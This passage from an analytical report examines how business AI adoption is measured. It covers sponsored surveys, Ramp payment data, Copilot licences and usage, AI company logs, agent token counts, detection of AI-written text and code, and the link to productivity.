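All four authors worked on AI agents in some capacity, according to Wiblin. They concluded that companies' AI tools fail because they can't learn or remember, and they named NANDA among the frameworks that would help. They also found that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about twice as often as tools built in-house, a result that helps anyone selling such tools to companies. The report openly describes its connection to NANDA, but Wiblin criticises it for not declaring a conflict of interest. A high failure rate for today's tools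 makes the next generation look more necessary, much as the gap McKinsey found between AI use and profit makes consultants look more necessary.

Critics of the 95% figure can also have commercial interests. Raynovich rejects it partly because his company's database of more than 130 corporate AI projects shows clear benefits, and he sells access to that database. He acknowledges that it is biased because it selects for successes, so it can show that some companies profit from AI but not how many do. The arithmetic in the NANDA report is enough to make the case against the 95% without the database.

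### Evidence that sponsorship biases results

The best evidence on how funding affects findings comes from medicine, where researchers can compare many industry-funded studies with independent ones. Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared them for drugs and medical devices in a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They found that studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely to report results favourable to the product and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

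The sponsored studies scored no worse on the usual measures of quality, and they did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment). The bias therefore probably comes from decisions that quality checks don't cover, such as what to compare a drug with and which results to publish. Sponsors of AI surveys make similar decisions when they choose a question or a headline.

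There seems to be no comparable review of AI adoption surveys, and reducing their results by 27% would not be justified. Sponsorship could affect these surveys more than medical trials, because medical researchers often have to register a trial's main outcome in advance and sponsors of business surveys don't. The direction of the effect also depends on what the sponsor sells. Averaging many sponsored surveys won't reliably cancel the errors, because companies that gain from high adoption figures may publish more surveys.

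A sponsor's interest can be a reason to check a number more carefully, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong. Independent evidence supported both Ramp's complaint about the official adoption rate and Atlassian's finding that people think less of colleagues who mention AI use.

### What a reader needs in order to use such a survey

Benaich advises stating the population, period and definition with every percentage. For a sponsored survey, readers also need to know how the sponsor found its respondents, how it weighted them and exactly what it asked.

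| Detail | McKinsey, 2026 | Use.AI, 2026 | NANDA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 1,719 people, mostly senior | 7,200 adults | 52 interviewees and 153 conference participants |
| How the sponsor found them | Online survey, source of invitations not given | Not given | Four conferences; source of interviewees not given |
| Weights | National GDP | Not given | Not given |
| Meaning of the headline | Regular use in at least one function | Would not reveal AI's role in work under one's own name | Changes within the report |
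| Questions and answers | Wording of some questions, many results | Selected results | Many interview questions, few tallies of answers |

Missing details limit how readers can use the figures. Nobody can treat McKinsey's 89% as an estimate for all companies without knowing how its respondents differ from everyone else. Comparisons over time are safer, particularly among the 552 people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, because changes in who took part can't affect their results. Tinkoff and colleagues say this group's answers matched those of the full sample. Without information about how Use.AI found its 7,200 respondents, readers can't apply its 46% to adults in general.

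## What payments and seat licences show

Payment records avoid some problems of surveys, because nobody has to remember using AI, recognise it or decide whether it counts as the firm's own use. But they only show what a firm bought, so they can leave out AI that staff use without the firm paying for it and include AI that nobody uses.

### How the Ramp AI Index works

Ramp sells corporate cards and software for paying invoices, and its AI index uses the payments that customers make through both. Ramp's models search receipts and bills for AI products, using merchant names and line items. A business counts as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product. The sample now includes more than 85,000 American businesses, according to Ramp.

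Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* puts the AI adoption rate among Ramp's customers at 45% in November 2025, and its *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* puts it at 50.6% in April 2026. The rate reached 55.9% in September, 12.1 points higher than a year before. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, puts it at 56.8% in October. These figures cover only Ramp's customers, although the FRED Blog describes the September figure as more than half of all businesses.

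Ramp has revised its method several times. In the summer of 2025 it reported a 0.5% fall in adoption. A month later, Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* described a new model that better captured new subscription products and some API spending (payments for connecting other software directly to an AI model). AI companies constantly launch products, so the index can show a false slowdown until Ramp updates its models to count them.

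A larger revision came in June 2026. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put OpenAI's share at 39.5% of businesses and described it as flat on the month, although Ramp had earlier reported 32.3% for April. The overall rate seems to have moved much less, because finding a second AI payment by a firm that was already counted doesn't raise it. The overall rate rose by about 1.1 points a month before April, 1.2 points between April and August and 0.8 points after that, so the revision probably added no more than a point or two to it.

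The same post said the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". Ramp's own index rose about one point a month over the past year, and at that pace it would take another three and a half years from October to reach 100%.

### What a payment record misses and overcounts

Ramp acknowledges that its index leaves out free tools and personal accounts. The index also misses AI that comes with other software at no extra charge, such as Google's Gemini in Workspace, and anything a customer buys with a card from another provider or through its bank. If Ramp applies its monthly rule literally, a firm that pays for a year's subscription in January drops out of the count from February to December.

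These gaps matter most for small firms. In the Ipsos poll, half of the people who used AI substantially for work had only a personal subscription or no subscription. But Ramp's count misses their employer only if the firm pays for no AI at all, which is quite likely in a business of five people and very unlikely in one of 5,000.

Unused subscriptions raise the measured adoption rate. A firm that subscribed to a chatbot for a trial and forgot to cancel counts as an adopter every month it is charged, even though a survey respondent there could truthfully say that the firm had not used AI in the past two weeks.

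The index also shows little about how much firms use AI, so Ramp now publishes spending per employee as well. The median firm that pays for AI spent $15.70 per employee in September 2026. If a chatbot seat cost $30 a month, that would buy seats for about half of the staff. The top 1% of firms spent a median of $9,568 per employee.

### Comparing Ramp's rate with the official one

Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses. In an explanation of its data, Ramp says that its typical customer is larger than most US firms, and that its customers grow faster than average and are "tech-forward". Fewer than 10% of its customers are software startups.

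Firm size and industry explain only part of the difference between Ramp's rate and the BTOS rate. Ramp's rate for small businesses was 50.0% in September, about twice the BTOS rate of 24.6% for all firms. Ramp's lowest published rate for any sector, 33.0% in accommodation and food, was also above the BTOS rate, so reweighting these groups could not bring Ramp's figure down to 24.6%. In health care, Ramp's rate was 42.5%, while the BTOS rate was between 25% and 28% in September and early October.

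The rest of the difference must come from how Ramp's customers differ from other firms of similar size and industry, or from what the two sources count. To show roughly how large this difference is, the last column of the table uses the earlier method for survey non-response, dividing the odds of AI adoption among Ramp's customers by the odds in the BTOS.

| Month of Ramp's figure | Ramp | BTOS, nearest fortnight | Ratio of odds |
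|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 45.0% | 17.3% | 3.9 |
| April 2026 | 50.6% | 19.8% | 4.1 |
| September 2026 | 55.9% | 24.6% | 3.9 |
| October 2026 | 56.8% | 25.0% | 3.9 |

If the BTOS were accurate, and paying for AI meant the same as using it, a firm that uses AI would be about four times as likely to be in Ramp's sample as a firm that doesn't. The true ratio is probably lower, because the BTOS seems to miss many firms that use AI.

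The ratio hardly changed, so the two sources agree closely on growth when it is measured by the odds, which rose by about 55% in both between November and September. Otherwise, which source shows faster growth depends on the measure. Ramp's rate rose by more percentage points (10.9 against 7.3), while the BTOS rate rose by more in proportion (42% against 24%).

The ratio would stay steady if both sources followed the same trend and Ramp's customers differed from other firms by a constant factor. Its steadiness is some reassurance about the trend, although the agreement could be partly luck. Ramp revised its method during these months, and its customer base has grown quickly, from just over 30,000 businesses when Ramp (2025) introduced the index. If newer customers are more like ordinary firms than the early ones were, the index understates growth. Following the same businesses from month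 to month would remove this problem, but Ramp doesn't mention doing this in its published method.

### From a licence to daily use

Large companies often buy AI as seat licences, each of which lets one named employee use a product. A seat count is a poor guide to actual use because several things have to happen after the purchase before anyone works with the tool. The following figures are illustrative and describe a company that buys 1,000 licences for 1,000 employees.

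| Stage | Number | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Seats sold | 1,000 | 100% |
| Seats assigned to an employee | 800 | 80% |
| People who use the tool at least once a month | 560 | 56% |
| People who use it on a typical working day | 200 | 20% |
| Hours of use per day, at 30 minutes per daily user | 100 of 8,000 | 1.25% |

Any of these percentages could appear in a report as the company's "adoption rate". The vendor could also truthfully say that 70% of users are active each month, since 560 of the 800 people with an assigned seat are.

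Seats and use can also grow at different rates. Suppose the company buys another 1,000 licences for staff who have less need of the tool, and 50 of those staff use it on a typical day. The number of seats doubles, but the number of daily users rises by only a quarter.

### What Microsoft discloses about Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million paid Copilot seats. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reports 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats in October. Copilot seats therefore equalled a little over 6% of the total, or more if their number grew between July and October. Many of the other seats belong to frontline workers, who may have little use for an assistant that drafts documents.

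Some of the 30 million seats come from very large contracts. Microsoft said that HSBC had committed to 200,000 seats and that NHS England was rolling Copilot out to 505,000 clinicians and staff. Contracts like these can add hundreds of thousands of seats before most employees have opened the tool. Microsoft has also begun to sell Copilot in a package called E7, with security software and tools for managing AI agents. A company that buys E7 mainly for its security features still gets a Copilot seat for each employee the package covers.

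Microsoft says much less about active use. It described "high usage" as monthly active use above 80% among a customer's users, and said that new customers now reached this level in days instead of months. Someone who uses Copilot once a month counts as an active user. If 80% of a company's users each opened it on only one of 21 working days, fewer than 4% would be using it on an average day. Actual daily use is presumably higher, but the 80% figure does not establish that.

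According to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Microsoft said in October that daily Copilot users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, but it gave no new user numbers. Without a starting number, a fivefold increase could mean a rise from 1 million to 5 million or from 4 million to 20 million. The growth rates also don't show whether existing licence holders used Copilot more or Microsoft sold more seats. No independent count of active users seems to exist.

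Seat counts may also become less informative as Microsoft bills more customers by usage. From 1 December 2026, usage-based billing is on by default for eligible services under the Copilot licences it sells to small and medium-sized businesses, though customers can turn it off by setting their spending limit to zero. Two companies with the same number of seats could therefore pay very different amounts.

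### An experiment with Copilot licences

The best evidence on what people do with a licence comes from a field experiment by Microsoft. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm recruited workers who used Microsoft's office software heavily, and a random half of them received Copilot for six months. The researchers compared the two groups using Microsoft's automatic activity records.

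Most people tried Copilot, but far fewer made a habit of it.

| Copilot use among workers who received a licence | Result |
|---|---|
| Used it at least once in six months | About 90% |
| Used it in an average week during the last two months | About 37% |
| Used it every week | 1.6% |
| Average share of weeks with any use | 41% |

Average use ranged from 6.3% to 75% of weeks across firms. Differences between firms explained 25.6% of the variation in individual use, compared with 11.8% for workers' earlier habits in email, meetings and documents, and less than 5% for industry. The researchers suspect that training and management explain some of the variation between firms, but they couldn't measure either. With so much variation, no single conversion factor can turn a company's licence count into an estimate of its users.

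The clearest effect was on email. Workers had spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on it before the experiment. Receiving a licence reduced this by 1.3 hours on average, counting people who ignored the tool. To estimate the saving for regular users, defined as people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the researchers in effect calculated

saving per regular user = average saving per licence ÷ extra share of regular users due to the licences

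This gave a saving of 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of email time. The ratio of the two published savings (1.3 ÷ 3.6) implies that the licences turned about 36% of recipients into regular users.

The calculation assumes that Copilot saved occasional users no time, so it probably overstates the saving for regular users. About 10% of recipients never used Copilot, which leaves roughly 54% as occasional users. If each of them saved half an hour a week, the saving per regular user would be 2.9 hours instead of 3.6. The estimate of 1.3 hours per licence doesn't depend on this assumption and is more useful to an employer deciding whether to buy licences for everybody.

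Regular users also seem to have finished documents 5–25% faster, although Dillon and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. These users did not write significantly more documents. Time in meetings did not change significantly either, even though people used Copilot more in Teams, the video meeting software, than in Outlook or Word. So frequent use of a tool is not good evidence that it has changed how people spend their time.

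The average for meetings may hide opposite changes at different firms. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which covered more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms in the early rollout, found as many firms with significant decreases in meeting time as with significant increases. Some firms may hold fewer meetings because staff can read a summary instead, while others may move more work into meetings because they have become more useful. But among 56 firms, chance would also produce some significant increases and decreases, in roughly equal numbers, so this is weak evidence that Copilot affected meetings.

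These rates of use may not apply to today's licences. Workers had an early version of Copilot, and each company could buy only 300 licences, so the typical participant had just one close colleague with access. Both probably reduced use, but the firms had volunteered for the experiment and may have chosen enthusiastic staff. There seems to be no newer randomised experiment of similar size. Microsoft's 30 million seats would represent about 11 million weekly users if the weekly rate of 37% still held, or 24 million if the rate were 80%.

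### Why revenue is a weak measure of adoption

AI companies' revenue may track use better than seat counts do, since customers who pay by use have less reason to buy what they don't need, but it also depends on accounting choices. In September 2026, many news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. (Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12.) Axios reported in October that this figure was about $20 billion too high. According to its sources, the $70 billion counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

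Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use OpenAI's models, and the cloud company passes $20 on to OpenAI. Revenue is $100 if the full sale is counted and $20 if only OpenAI's share is counted, though the customer has used the same amount of AI either way. Comparing a $50 billion figure calculated one way with a $70 billion figure calculated the other way would show 40% growth when there may have been none.

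Revenue also grows faster or slower than use when prices change. In the four weeks to 23 October 2026, customers of Ramp's tool for tracking AI spending used 37.1% more tokens but spent only 8.9% more on them, which implies that the average price fell by about 21%. When prices rise, revenue can overstate growth in use. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reports that OpenAI had raised prices by up to 92% with its GPT-5.5 model.

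Even at constant prices, revenue would mostly reflect the behaviour of a few very heavy users. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, presumably counting only Ramp's customers. If those businesses spend 10% more, total revenue rises by 8%, the same as if the other 99% spent 40% more. In October, engineering teams also accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, so a revenue boom could come almost entirely from programmers at technology companies while most workers' use of AI stayed the same.

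Early spending figures can even show the wrong direction of change. In its update for August 2026, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that monthly spending among the top 1% of firms had fallen by 9.7%, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee. Ramp warned that the figures could change, since late transactions had already raised its July estimate from about $7,400. Comparing a month that includes its late payments with one that does not yet include them tends to show a fall. Ramp later put the August figure at $8,568, so spending rose by about 7% unless Ramp has also raised the July figure considerably.

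## What usage logs and traces in finished work show

AI companies automatically record how people use their products, so usage logs don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. They also reflect what people do with AI more closely than licence counts do. But logs record messages and sessions rather than workers or firms, and each company can measure only its own part of the market.

### What AI companies count

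Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index based on its usage logs. Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day for the June 2026 edition, while each earlier edition used a single week. In *New building blocks for understanding AI use*, Anthropic (2026) explains that its chat logs capture consumer use and its API logs mostly capture business use.

OpenAI's equivalent is a data series called Signals. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (October 2026) sorts consumers' use of ChatGPT for work into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), Signals covers individual plans, so it leaves out employees who use a company account.

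Microsoft estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 have used a generative AI product from any company. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that the estimate relies partly on anonymised records from more than a billion Windows devices. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) says the company adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices.

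| | Anthropic Economic Index | OpenAI Signals | Microsoft diffusion reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company counts | Claude conversations and API requests | Messages on individual ChatGPT plans | People who use generative AI |
| Main result | Shares of tasks and outputs | Shares of work activities | Share of the working-age population |
| Main omissions | Rival products, Claude bought through other companies | Rival products, company accounts | Purpose of use, direct records from other devices |

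Of the three, only Microsoft's produces an adoption rate, and its American figure is surprisingly low. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts it at 33.0% for the second quarter of 2026. In the RPS, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 said in May that they used generative AI at work or elsewhere.

The slightly different age ranges can't explain a gap of 29 points. Microsoft infers use on phones and Apple computers from use on Windows, so it could easily miss people who only use a chatbot on their phone. The RPS recruits its respondents online and may attract keener users, but its designers found that its figures for ChatGPT closely matched those of a survey that sampled home addresses at random. That makes the RPS more believable for the US. Microsoft's figures may be even less reliable for some other countries. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of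 working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) reports limited coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

### What the logs leave out

Chat logs cover only people who use the product, so they can't show what share of workers use AI. Readers can easily forget this when they see figures like OpenAI's for its business customers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), requests to OpenAI's most capable reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026. All requests per active user rose only 1.4-fold, so most of the increase came from people switching models. Both figures are averages over active users, so they would rise if the least interested employees stopped using ChatGPT altogether.

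The logs often don't show whether somebody is working, either. Anthropic classifies about 35% of Claude conversations as personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends, but some requests are hard to classify from their text alone. A translated letter, for example, may look the same whether it is for work or personal use. Anthropic classifies 42% of conversations that produce a translation as work and 44% as personal.

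Usage logs also don't usually show the user's occupation or employer. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't conclusively identify the jobs of people who make work requests. If a firm's staff used three rival chatbots on personal accounts, their activity would be split across three companies' logs, and nobody could combine it into a record of the firm's AI use.

Outside researchers can't easily fill these gaps. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) says that data on real use are concentrated in a handful of AI companies, which often publish analyses that answer their own questions. Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude's logs but still collected the data for them.

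### How a model sorts a chat into a task

Companies use AI models to classify the conversations. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) describes asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the use was for work, education or private life. To identify work tasks, companies usually choose from a list in O\*NET, an American database of the tasks that make up each occupation. One level of that list has 332 categories, such as editing documents and designing computer systems.

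O\*NET describes tasks partly by their purpose, which a chat may not reveal. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin, Deming and Tyler Schumacher give the example of an economics professor who asks a chatbot to help analyse data for a research project.

1. In O\*NET, this belongs under "Research topics in area of expertise", one of the main tasks of an economics professor.
2. The classifier has the text of the chat, which is about data, but not the professor's occupation.
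3. It may therefore choose "Analyze data to identify trends, relationships, or patterns", which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors.
4. A researcher who then uses O\*NET to turn tasks into occupations will credit the chat to some other occupation that does list data analysis.

The classifier labels the activity correctly, but the final statistic shows AI use in the wrong occupation. Editing is even more prone to this error because lawyers, managers and scientists all edit, but O\*NET includes most of their editing in larger tasks, such as drafting legal documents.

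Even with perfect classification, a task's share of chats would not be its adoption rate. The number of chats about a task depends on three things:

chats about a task = workers who do it × share who use AI for it × chats per user

Suppose 2,000 workers write reports, 500 write code, and half of each group uses AI. If each report writer who uses AI sends one message and each programmer who uses it sends ten, the log will contain 1,000 messages about reports and 2,500 about code. Code will make up 71% of the messages, although both groups use AI at the same rate. If everyone in both groups started using AI, code's share would still be 71%.

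Changes in these shares are just as easy to misread. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, describes a fall that could be mistaken for a loss of interest in using AI for writing. If total requests grew by more than 62% over that period, the number of writing requests went up.

### Comparing the logs with a survey

Bick and his colleagues tested how well the logs match what workers report. In four rounds of the RPS from August 2025 to May 2026, they asked people their occupation and showed them its ten most important O\*NET tasks. They asked which of these tasks people did, and which of those they regularly used generative AI for. They then compared each task's share of AI use in the survey with its share in logs from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

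A correlation of 1 would mean that two sources' shares rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Sources compared | Correlation of task shares | Correlation of task rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 |
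| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 |

All the correlations between task shares are below 0.4, including those between one company's logs and another's. The task rankings agree better because a few very large categories affect them less. The ten largest tasks make up 53% of use in the ChatGPT logs, 46% in Claude's and 61% in Copilot's, but only 22% in the survey.

The next table shows the largest task in each source. The last column gives the share of American workers whose occupation includes the task in O\*NET.

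| Task | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers with this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing written material | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Designing computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gathering information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Directing an organisation's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

People in almost any office job might do the top three tasks. Hardly any chat would state that its purpose is to direct an organisation's operations. This fits the researchers' explanation that classifiers put chats from many occupations into a few categories with generic names.

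Merging the 332 categories into nine broad ones raises the correlation with the survey to 0.58 for ChatGPT and 0.56 for Claude, but only to 0.20 for Copilot, so confusion between similar categories doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The products also attract different users, and OpenAI classifies each message separately, while Anthropic and Microsoft classify whole conversations.

The survey's design also affects its results. Respondents can report using AI for editing only if O\*NET lists editing among the ten main tasks of their occupation, so the survey's 0.1% depends on the database as much as ChatGPT's 15.1% depends on the classifier. Giving each occupation its own list also spreads the answers over many tasks. And the survey counts a task once per worker, whether they use AI for it every hour or every month. These differences would make two sources disagree even if both were perfectly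 accurate. The survey also began asking about tasks only in August 2025, whereas the Copilot conversations date from 2024 and Anthropic released the Claude data in March 2025.

The low correlations therefore don't show that the companies misdescribe what people type. But several employment studies have used chat logs to estimate AI use by occupation, and the low correlations are a good reason not to. The same problem appears in Anthropic's own survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Managers make up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions. Some of that gap may come from who answered the survey, and some from managers using Claude for tasks other than managing.

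Part of the apparent mismatch between chats and occupations may be real. *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Chin and Richmond, 2026), finds that 16.8% of work messages concern tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. For example, a salesperson who builds a website with ChatGPT is doing a web developer's task. These messages make up 43.5% of the work messages that are specific to any occupation, so only about 39% of all work messages are occupation-specific. The other 61% reveal little about the user's occupation.

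Even within one occupation, a task's share of sessions is a poor guide to its importance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6% of their working time. Scientists in a survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance to their results.

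### What happens to the counts when agents do the work

Agents weaken the link between how much work AI does and the number of users, chats or tokens in a log. Anthropic reports that the median conversation that produces a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, its agent for general office work, involves 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its programming agent, the median session that produces one contains a single human prompt. If a company's writers all moved from chat to Claude Code, their prompts could fall by more than 90% while they produced the same number of posts.

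With programmatic access, a company's software sends requests to a model through an API, and there may be no human user. Suppose, for illustration, that a company needs 100 reports a week and can produce them in three ways.

| How the company produces 100 reports | Users | Human prompts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten employees work with a chatbot | 10 | 1,300 | 2 million |
| Two employees direct an agent | 2 | 100 | 20 million |
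| Software requests the reports automatically | 0 | 0 | 1 million |

The output is the same in every row, but when the company switches to an agent, its AI use appears to fall if measured by users or prompts and to rise tenfold if measured by tokens. Conversely, a company that builds a chatbot for its customers may appear in the AI provider's logs as a single API customer whether ten people use the chatbot or ten million.

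Token counts include work done without a human user, but different kinds of work need very different numbers of tokens. In Anthropic's data, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many as the median. Building one app therefore adds more to the count than 15 explanations do. Agents also add to the total by rereading files and checking their own work, and staff can inflate it deliberately.

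Token counts do carry some economic information, since Anthropic finds that conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations tend to use more tokens. But there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about their tasks use about a twentieth of the tokens.

Counting hours doesn't solve the problem either. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. An adoption rate can't show this because it can't exceed 100%, however many agents each person runs. But six agent hours aren't equivalent to six hours of human work, and people may not look at much of what the agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

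Billing data have the same weakness, because a firm can double its credit use by running the same agents for longer. Millward reports that the number of Copilot customers consuming credits under usage-based billing grew by more than 75% in the third quarter of 2026, and that credit use by agents on GitHub, Microsoft's platform for sharing code, more than doubled.

Anthropic has started to classify what each conversation produces, and found an output such as a document, an explanation or a piece of code in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. Counting outputs would count a blog post once whether it took 13 rounds in one product or one prompt in another, but it would still include reports that nobody opened.

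### Finding AI-written text in company documents

Researchers can also look for signs of AI in the work that companies publish, which doesn't require access to logs or people to report that they used AI. The usual method estimates how much of a large body of text is AI-generated without classifying individual documents.

Researchers first collect documents from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people almost certainly wrote. They have a language model write similar documents, then compare how often each word appears in the two sets. New documents should fall somewhere in between:

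AI share = (rate in new text − rate in human text) ÷ (rate in AI text − rate in human text)

If a word appears in 1% of human-written sentences, 9% of AI-written sentences and 3% of sentences in new press releases, the estimated share of AI-written sentences in those releases is (3 − 1) ÷ (9 − 1), or 25%. In practice, researchers combine many words and test the method on mixtures whose AI share they already know.

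Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to documents from January 2022 to September 2024 in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. By late 2024, AI had written or substantially changed up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and just under 10% of the text in small firms' job advertisements. A few months later, only about 7% of firms reported using AI in response to the Census Bureau's narrow question about production.

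These percentages don't convert directly into adoption rates. If 24% of the text comes from AI, about a quarter of companies may use AI to write whole press releases, or every company may use it to write about a quarter of each one. Companies that issue press releases aren't typical, and an outside agency may have written the text. The method also misses anyone who uses AI to find ideas or check facts and then writes the document without it. In the RPS, 80% of public relations specialists use generative AI for their job, far above the share of AI text in press releases, although the survey is also more recent.

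*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell et al., 2025), a later study, judged articles individually. Jenna Russell and colleagues ran a commercial detector on 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, and it classified about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. When the researchers examined 100 of the flagged articles by hand, they found that only five disclosed any AI use. Few readers would have known about AI use in the rest, though the newspapers' managers may well have.

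### Finding AI-written code

The best-known estimate for software comes from Simone Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?* They trained a classifier on functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) written by people and on AI versions of the same functions. To make the AI versions, they had one model describe each human function in words and another write code from the description. They then applied the classifier to more than 30 million GitHub contributions by about 160,000 developers.

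AI wrote an estimated 29% of the Python functions that American developers contributed by the end of 2024, up from about 5% in 2022. The figure covers public code in one programming language, so it may not apply to the private software that most companies run on. It also predates Claude Code and is probably far too low for late 2026.

Some coding agents leave a more direct trace. By default, Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as a co-author to each contribution. Counting these lines produces few false positives, but developers can turn them off and many other tools leave no such mark, so the count is a minimum. It can also rise or fall when a company changes its tool's default settings.

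### How detection goes wrong

AI detectors can misclassify a large share of individual documents. In a 2023 study, Liang and other colleagues gave seven detectors 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly classified an average of 61% as AI-written. Detectors have improved since then, but this kind of error would make AI use look higher in firms where many staff write in a second language.

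Estimates for a whole body of text are safer because researchers can test their method on documents from before ChatGPT, which should contain almost no AI writing, and correct for the false positives. This correction works only while neither human nor AI writing changes, as the example of the single word shows.

| Situation | Human sentences with the word | AI sentences with the word | New sentences with the word | True AI share |
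|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the researchers assumed | 1% | 9% | 3% | 25% |
| New models use the word less | 1% | 5% | 3% | 50% |
| People pick up the word from AI | 2% | 9% | 3% | 14% |

Researchers who kept using the old rates would report 25% in all three cases. Editing has the same effect as a new model, because removing typical AI phrases from a draft makes it look more human. Some writers seem to do this deliberately. "Delve" became rarer in scientific abstracts after early 2024, by which time researchers had publicised it as a word ChatGPT uses often.

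This makes trends in detected AI text hard to interpret. Liang and colleagues found that growth levelled off in 2024 but could not tell whether companies had stopped expanding their use or newer models had become harder to detect. Researchers could reduce the problem by recalibrating their method with each major model and publishing both the old and new estimates for the same documents.

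## Why reported productivity gains may be wrong

An employee who saves an hour with AI may not raise her firm's measured productivity. Labour productivity is output divided by labour. Statisticians usually measure output by sales, adjusted for price changes, and labour by headcount or paid hours. The saved hour therefore raises measured productivity only if the firm sells more or pays for less labour.

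### From saved time to measured output

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week. Forty of them use AI, and each saves 5% of their working time, or two hours a week. Together they save 80 of the firm's 4,000 weekly hours, or 2%. The effect on measured productivity depends on what happens to those 80 hours.

| Use of the 80 hours | What really changes | Change in recorded output per paid hour |
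|---|---|---|
| More output, which the firm sells | Output rises | About 2% |
| Fewer paid hours for the same output | Labour falls | About 2% |
| Better work at the same price | Quality rises | None, unless statisticians adjust for quality |
| Checking and correcting what AI produced | Nothing | None |
| Unreported rest | Employees work less | None |

In every case, the 40 users could truthfully say in a survey that AI had made them faster at drafting. An economist who inferred a 2% productivity gain from their answers would be right about the first two rows, and about the third if productivity includes quality.

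Quality is especially hard to measure in services, where it is often unclear what a unit of output is. *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, reports that finance and insurance made a negative contribution to British productivity growth, although the sector is large and has adopted AI heavily. One possible explanation is that output was mismeasured, and another is that unrelated problems outweighed the gains from AI.

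Working with AI also takes time. In a 2026 survey by Epoch AI, workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. They used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and substantially reworked or redid only 5%. Rewriting bad output is therefore probably not the main reason AI saved no time on so many tasks. The time spent writing prompts and reading the results may matter more.

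### What hidden use can and cannot hide

If employees secretly use AI to produce more and the firm sells the extra output, its accounts record the sales but don't show that AI caused them. An executive may credit a new manager or a training course. An economist would find the gain in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, but wouldn't know what caused it.

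Unreported rest, by contrast, adds no output. When workers rest in the time they save so that their targets aren't raised (the ratchet effect), the firm's measured productivity stays the same.

Hidden use can also distort comparisons between firms. Suppose AI raises output per worker by 2% wherever staff use it, and a researcher compares firms that report using AI with those that don't. If staff use AI at a third of the firms that don't report it, the average gain across that whole group is 0.67%. The researcher would find a difference of 1.33% and underestimate the effect of AI by a third.

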